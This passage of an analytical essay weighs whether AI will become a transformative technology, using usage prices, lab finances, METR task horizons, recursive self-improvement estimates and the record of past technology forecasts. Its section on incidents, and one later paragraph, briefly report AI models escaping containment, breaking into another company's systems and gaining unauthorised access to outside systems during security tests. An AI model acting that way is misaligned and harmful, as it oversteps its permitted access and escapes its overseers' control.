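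There is also some evidence of further invention. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more new firms in the industries where AI could help founders most. People in many fields already use AI directly, so it has a better claim to be a general-purpose technology than nanotechnology had at a similar stage, although most of the money still comes from one field.

### Cheaper to use, dearer to develop

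The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Companies that build on AI models pay by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of more than 99 per cent in two years, far faster than the price of solar panels has ever fallen.

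Prices were still falling in late 2026. Ramp's customers paid 21 per cent less per million tokens in October than in September, while their total spending on AI rose by 1.65 per cent. If all of that spending had been on tokens, their token use would have risen by about 29 per cent. Some of the fall may have come from customers switching to cheaper models, particularly for support work, rather than from price cuts.

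The cost of building the most advanced models, by contrast, has risen, as the cost of building American nuclear plants did. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. On that trend, the most expensive run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The resemblance is limited because a company can copy a trained model for almost nothing. A $1 billion reactor serves one region, while a model that costs $1 billion to train and has 1.2 billion users costs less than a dollar per user. Developers can therefore afford rising training costs as long as the number of paying customers, or what each one pays, grows too.

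It is less clear whether prices cover costs. General Electric's fixed-price reactors looked cheap because the company was losing money on them. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, spending about $1.03 per dollar, down from $2.76 in 2025. Both companies' spending includes research and training as well as the cost of answering customers, and OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Anthropic's accounts suggest that AI companies can sell at current prices without large losses, though OpenAI has not shown that it can.

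*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company is therefore relying heavily on further growth.

AI looks much more like solar panels than nuclear reactors in what it costs to use. If progress at the frontier became unaffordable, existing models would still be cheap to run, so people could keep using them. But the lack of progress would be a serious obstacle to transformative AI, which may need much better models.

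### What firms have gained so far

In most office work, the alternative to AI is paying a person. Wages usually rise, so unlike hydrogen cars, AI doesn't face a rival that keeps getting cheaper. The complements, meaning the other things AI needs to be useful, are a bigger problem, and firms have so far reported small gains from AI.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 per cent of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three. According to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian article promoting an AI course, an October revision of the survey covered seven countries. In that version, 78 per cent of firms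 used AI, and executives credited it with raising annual productivity growth by only 0.2 per cent.

Programming shows one reason for the gap. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. A bottleneck could explain why releases rose so much less than coding. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to release a product, 36 of them for writing code. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13, but the other 64 hours of planning, testing and approval remain. Each release then takes about 77 hours, so the team can release only about 30 per cent more products in the same time. Demand may be a second limit, since downloads didn't keep pace with releases.

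Firms could remove some bottlenecks by reorganising, as factories did when they took down the overhead shafts. Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude for complex work had to give it a lot of background information, which some could gather only after costly work on their records. The OECD also expects that firms will need to invest more and change how they work to see gains. If firms are already making those changes, official figures would understate the benefits at first because of the J-curve.

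Firms are spending on at least some of the complements. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang, although much of this pays for AI itself rather than for reorganised work. Small firms are falling behind. The gap in AI use between businesses with at least 250 employees and those with fewer than 50 grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

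Employment figures can't yet show whether the gains are delayed or absent. In a model by Esposito and Zhang, a sudden improvement in AI would cut the hours of work that firms hire by 4.6 per cent, and American payrolls have shown no such fall. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would dip by only 0.23 per cent before recovering. Payroll data are too imprecise to distinguish a dip that small from no effect. Other studies disagree about particular groups. One found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed American jobs had fallen by 16 per cent relative to others, while a Danish study ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after adoption.

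AI resembles factory electricity before 1919 more than hydrogen cars, since the number of users and investment are both growing while measured gains remain small. But computers went through the same stage, and the faster growth they eventually brought didn't last.

### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

METR, an American research organisation, measures reliability by the length of task that an AI system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this "time horizon" was just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025. The horizon for success four times in five was only about 15 minutes.

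A simple curve fits those two results. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the time a person needs for the task, the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

This curve gives a success rate of 50 per cent when t = h and 80 per cent when t is a quarter of h. The rate reaches 99 per cent when t is about a hundredth of h, which is 36 seconds for a model with a one-hour horizon. Newer models have far longer horizons. On the same curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. The 99 per cent figures are only a rough guide, because they extrapolate well beyond the two results used to fit the curve.

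The trend is encouraging. METR found that the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, whereas the distance between human takeovers in Waymo's test cars took about 13 months to double. The share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a whole task with little discussion also rose, from 27 per cent in late 2024 to 39 per cent in August 2025. That rise could reflect better models or users who have learned what to delegate.

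METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, however, because a computer usually has to be able to score the result. Some jobs also need more reliability than others. A programmer who can test a piece of code in a minute may gain from a system that fails one time in five, as Digital gained from XCON despite its mistakes. A company that lets AI issue refunds or change customer records on its own needs reliability closer to that of a driverless taxi. AI is already reliable enough for work that people check. On long unsupervised tasks, it resembles driverless cars around 2020, which were improving quickly but worked only in favourable conditions.

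### Incidents, pauses and the law

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. After these and other incidents, developers paused some training and testing, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release.

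These pauses have done little to slow the spread of AI. They affected the newest models, while customers kept using the ones already on sale. The 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, by contrast, closed many routes to all supersonic civil aircraft. OpenAI has since released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption was short. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow the development of advanced models only together with the rest of the industry. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

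OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed roughly flat from the end of September to the end of November, about 20 per cent below the company's target. The safety problems may have contributed, but so may competition from Anthropic or falling prices, and it is impossible to tell from the published figures how much each mattered.

Regulation could still become a serious obstacle, as it did for American nuclear power. An AI incident that hurt many people could persuade governments to restrict which models companies may sell or what those models may do without supervision. These rules would probably slow the most capable systems first, so they would matter more to forecasts of transformative AI than to everyday uses such as drafting letters.

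### More than a niche, but not yet transformative

The best argument that AI is still a niche technology is that a few companies provide much of the revenue. One could fairly describe it as an expensive tool for programmers, offered alongside a free chatbot. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1 per cent of Ramp's customers provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. The median company in that 1 per cent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 across all Ramp's customers. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue.

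Growth has also slowed, which would be the first visible sign of a ceiling. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, using the figures in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026), and then by about 47 per cent in the third. But 47 per cent in three months is still very fast, and because prices are falling, revenue understates the growth in use. Anthropic also has many more large customers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier.

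Forecasts that AI will remain a niche technology now look very unlikely to come true, because most adults in the larger economies already use generative AI at least occasionally. Hydrogen cars and home 3D printers never came close to that level of use. A crash in AI companies' shares would not reverse this adoption, since the existing models are cheap to run, and railways and the internet both kept their users after investors lost money.

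The evidence that AI will be transformative is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of world output. The OECD estimates that the AI adopted so far could add between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, most of which has yet to appear in economic data. If productivity normally grows by 1 per cent a year, the higher estimate would raise that to 1.6 per cent, while Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition of transformative AI requires at least 3 per cent.

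These estimates describe the effects of today's AI at today's level of use, so they can't rule out a much larger change later. In 1919, productivity figures for American factories showed little sign of the surge that followed. But even electricity did not change society as much as the industrial revolution had. To match the industrial revolution, AI would have to become far more capable or far more deeply embedded in work than it is at the end of 2026. The number of people who use it now is weak evidence about whether either will happen.

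## How far the record counts against forecasts of transformative AI

Someone who doubts that AI will be transformative can point to the poor record of past forecasts. Only 45 per cent of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely in 1967 had arrived by 2000, and most of those were far smaller changes than transformative AI would be. Forecasts of runaway progress are also older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal output into a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

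Inside knowledge did little to improve forecasts of nanotechnology. Officials close to the field expected a new industrial revolution, and people who feared the technology made a similar mistake. Drexler wanted governments to prepare for dangerous assemblers, which nobody has built. Fear of a technology is weak evidence that it is coming, because the people who fear it and the people who promote it may be assuming the same capabilities. With AI, too, those who expect it to cure most diseases and those who expect it to kill everyone both assume extremely capable systems.

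Even the technologies that succeeded spread slowly. American factories took about four decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Anthropic (2025) notes that farm households got electricity more than 30 years after cities did.

The record is a good argument against being sure that AI will transform society by a particular year in the near future. It is a much weaker argument against the forecast that AI will do so eventually, because electricity took longer than expected but still transformed society.

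### AI as "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) builds this history into a general account of how AI will spread. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean that AI is minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, so he expects transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition. He disagrees with many other forecasters about how long it will take and whether a laboratory breakthrough could bring it on suddenly.

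The two computer scientists divide the process into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products from them, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations, industries and laws adapt. In software, the last stage might mean companies write their own programs instead of buying them. Narayanan expects this stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even among programmers.

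Part of his evidence is that reliability has improved much less than ability. His team at Princeton University tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI system with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at random on any task three times in ten. A company that used it for one task a day would then have only a 17 per cent chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure.

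In 2025 many people took the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 as support for the theory that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) called this a misunderstanding. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if models keep improving quickly, so the quality of a new model neither supports nor refutes the theory. They also expect surprises. Few people foresaw that flattering chatbots would harm some users, while the AI manipulation of elections that many predicted had not happened.

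Only evidence about deployment can therefore test the theory. If firms in many industries reorganised around AI within five years and productivity jumped, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. They have been reluctant to make more detailed predictions. When the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI quickly becoming superintelligent, asked them what 2027 would look like, the two said it would be much like 2025 but declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

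Their position on self-improving AI has also shifted a little. In 2025 they wrote that the limits on AI's effects would hold even if AI improved itself, because many of those limits lie outside the technology. In 2026 Narayanan said the theory was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, made future effects unlike past ones. He still doubts that self-improvement alone would do this. But many people who expect transformative AI soon are predicting such a discontinuity, so a theory that holds only without one can't show that they are wrong.

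### Why AI might spread differently

People had to redesign factories to suit the electric motor, but an AI system may be able to do some of the equivalent work itself. It can write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, organise the company's records and help train the staff.

That would shorten some delays more than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human experts at diagnosis in research settings often take another three to five years to reach wide use, because they need regulatory approval, integration into clinics and doctors trained to use them. AI could help with the integration and training, but developers would still have to convince a regulator that the system was safe.

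Narayanan's example is clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. If finding a drug takes 3 years and testing it takes 12, an AI that found the drug instantly would cut patients' wait from 15 years to 12. But most drugs that enter trials fail, so AI could also help by choosing better candidates. If the share that succeeded rose from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, though each would still take 12 years to test. A bottleneck outside the technology can therefore delay a large change without making it much smaller.

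AI could also matter a great deal without changing most homes or jobs, as nuclear weapons did. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. She also argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. That is correct, but it is not a reason to expect AI to break with them.

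Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But in incidents in 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. This is evidence against their claim as a general rule, because it shows that a laboratory can affect other people before it has sold anything.

### AI that speeds up AI research

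The most important defence of near-term forecasts is that AI may speed up its own development. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". He co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in people believing this. In February, the American think tank FAI predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of it AI.

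Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI's help would be enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Their condition is

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 per cent. They set it at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score, so c is about 6.5 (0.065 ÷ 0.01). The term b is the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra point. For the product to exceed 1, b must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

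They roughly estimate that b has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 if b were 15 per cent. The whole product is therefore around 0.6, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although they find that it has been getting stronger.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. In the model, if the product stayed at 0.6 while the other inputs kept growing, algorithms would eventually improve at least 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help.

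The finding is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They base a on an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which covers only the first stage of training. They also list an estimate of a tenfold annual gain for the whole development process. If that figure is used and nothing else changes, a rises to about 2.1 and the threshold for b falls to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has grown faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort has achieved less, which raises the threshold.

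The estimate of b is no firmer, because it depends on how much faster engineers say AI makes them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave roughly 4 times. Anthropic also says each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, and AI tools have already raised programmers' activity far more than the number of programs they release. Better evidence would be the share of technical advances that AI produced, or how research budgets divide between people, experiments and running AI, but the laboratories have published very little of either.

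Even a self-sustaining loop might not last or spread. AI does best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. If that program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues think AI research may therefore have "growth spurts" that end when the remaining tasks limit progress. The laboratories could also become very good at improving algorithms without making AI much better at nursing or running a company.

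Narayanan points out that "self-improvement" could mean anything from automating trial and error to replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. A laboratory's announcement that it had achieved self-improvement would mean little unless it said which tasks people no longer did.

### Molecular assemblers and future AI

Unlike molecular assemblers, AI exists, and sales of each generation of models help pay for the next.

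But the forecast of transformation concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so the difference is smaller than it looks. In 1986 Drexler could point to working ribosomes, but they did not prove that rigid machines could build diamond. Today's models can write programs and pass difficult exams, but that doesn't prove that software can run a research programme for years without people. Both forecasts depend on a step from something that works to something nobody has built.

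The step for AI looks easier in at least two ways. Human researchers show that a physical system can do original research, while nothing in nature shows that a machine can build diamond parts atom by atom. Researchers can also measure progress towards the goal with tests such as METR's, and they never had such tests for assemblers. Neither point shows that current methods will reach that goal.

The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* is more concerned with what happens if the forecast fails. Nanotechnology survived the loss of its original vision because the useful chemistry did not depend on tiny robots, and companies could stop using the word. The essay argues that this will be harder for AI, since its name, coined for a 1956 conference, already contains the promise of a thinking machine. Nanotechnology also had public funders who were willing to wait. The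 essay estimates that AI has attracted at least ten times as much money, mostly from private investors, and predicts that prices will crash if those investors stop believing in human-like AI.

The essay's point about money is sound, but its point about the name is less convincing because one of its own examples counts against it. People stopped thinking of chess programs as intelligent once computers could beat every human player, so particular uses of AI can be absorbed into ordinary software even if the field keeps its name. Nanotechnology's history suggests that this could happen widely, leaving AI in most products without causing a second industrial revolution.

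### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Some recent forecasts of AI progress were far too low. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent, and the best model scored 50. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave AI about a 9 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records gave it about 2 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

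Researchers have also moved their long-range forecasts earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These revisions suggest that progress had surprised the researchers, but they don't show that the new dates are right. The 69-year gap between such similar milestones also makes it hard to take either date literally. Some respondents may have expected very slow adoption, but changing only the wording of a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

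Other forecasts were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has since grown, even though radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically.

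In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like*, an essay that made predictions about both AI technology and society. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about society were mostly wrong, and that he has conceded this.

Forecasters in the past few years have therefore tended to underestimate AI's test results and overestimate how quickly those results would change jobs and society. That fits the normal-technology account, but the evidence is a handful of well-known cases. Simon's forecast shows that predictions about AI's abilities can also be decades too early. Nobody can yet calculate an accuracy rate for forecasts of human-level AI, because too few of the predicted dates have passed.

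### Choosing past cases to compare

To use the record, a forecaster has to combine a base rate with evidence about AI itself. Bayes' rule does this with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the forecast is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose 20 per cent of comparable forecasts came true. Before considering the evidence about AI, the odds that the forecast is true are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If that evidence is five times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, the odds rise to 1.25, a probability of 56 per cent. If the evidence is only twice as likely, the odds rise to 0.5, a probability of 33 per cent.

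| Base rate | Evidence twice as likely if the forecast is true | Evidence five times as likely if the forecast is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 45% | 62% | 80% |

The base rate depends on which cases count as comparable, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. The rate is 45 per cent for the innovations on the 1967 list. It is close to zero for predictions of a change as large as the industrial revolution, because people have made many of them and Karnofsky's definition recognises only two precedents in history. It looks very high for general-purpose technologies, but only because economists classify technologies this way after they have succeeded. AI belongs to all three groups, and the historical record doesn't show which one matters most.

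History doesn't settle how strong the evidence is either. Testing whether fast adoption is five times more likely before a transformation would require early-stage data on many transformations. There have been only two, and there is no survey data from early farmers. The internet also spread quickly, though more slowly than AI by Anthropic's count, and it did not transform society as much as those two did. Fast adoption alone should therefore probably raise the odds of transformative AI only a little. A research loop that had clearly become self-sustaining should raise them much more, but no earlier case shows by how much.

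Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they compare AI only with technologies that spread quickly, they have already used AI's rapid spread to choose the base rate, and can't use it again to raise the odds.

### Whether the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about transformative AI are mainly about how history works, not about the technology. They say every position depends on answers to three questions that science cannot settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead people can usefully predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

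The disagreement between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis supports them. Modis supplied much of the data on long-term change for one of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil sees endless exponential growth in it, while Modis sees the middle of an S-shaped curve that will level off. Modis's method has also had failures. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans are now online. Sarma and colleagues offer further support, reporting that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI.

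The claim still goes too far. If software did the work of a million scientists, the effect on society would be the same whether or not it was truly intelligent. The question about innovation can be partly measured, at least for the next few years. If audited data showed that the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition was 0.2 or 1.5, people on one side should change their minds whatever they think about history. Fisher and Severini also say that anyone who believes in near-term human-level AI must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. But AI would only have to reach human level before its progress levelled off, which is compatible with Modis's curve.

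The argument works better for forecasts about 2100 than for forecasts about 2030. There is little to measure over the longer period, so forecasters have to rely mostly on a general view of history.

### Confidence, dates and preparation

The record is a good reason to distrust near-certainty in either direction, because neither side has produced evidence strong enough to justify it. A forecaster who starts from a base rate of 20 per cent needs evidence 76 times more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false to reach 95 per cent confidence. A sceptic who starts from the same rate needs evidence about 25 times more likely if the forecast is false to get down to 1 per cent.

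A forecast of transformative AI should give separate dates for when AI can do the work, when organisations widely use it and when society has changed. The survey and Kokotajlo's essay both suggest that these dates can be far apart. Each date should be a range narrow enough to be useful, unlike Drexler's ten to fifty years for assemblers.

Many decisions don't require an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if transformative AI arrived. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 5 per cent, so someone who puts that chance at 33 per cent and someone who puts it at 56 per cent should both support it. If it cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 50 per cent and they would disagree. The two sides can therefore agree most easily on cheap precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour measures that help institutions adapt to surprises.

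Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, in which officials prepare for a serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing in advance the events that would trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. They would delay retraining programmes until there is evidence of lost jobs, but base security measures on what AI systems can do, because waiting for evidence of harm could mean acting too late.
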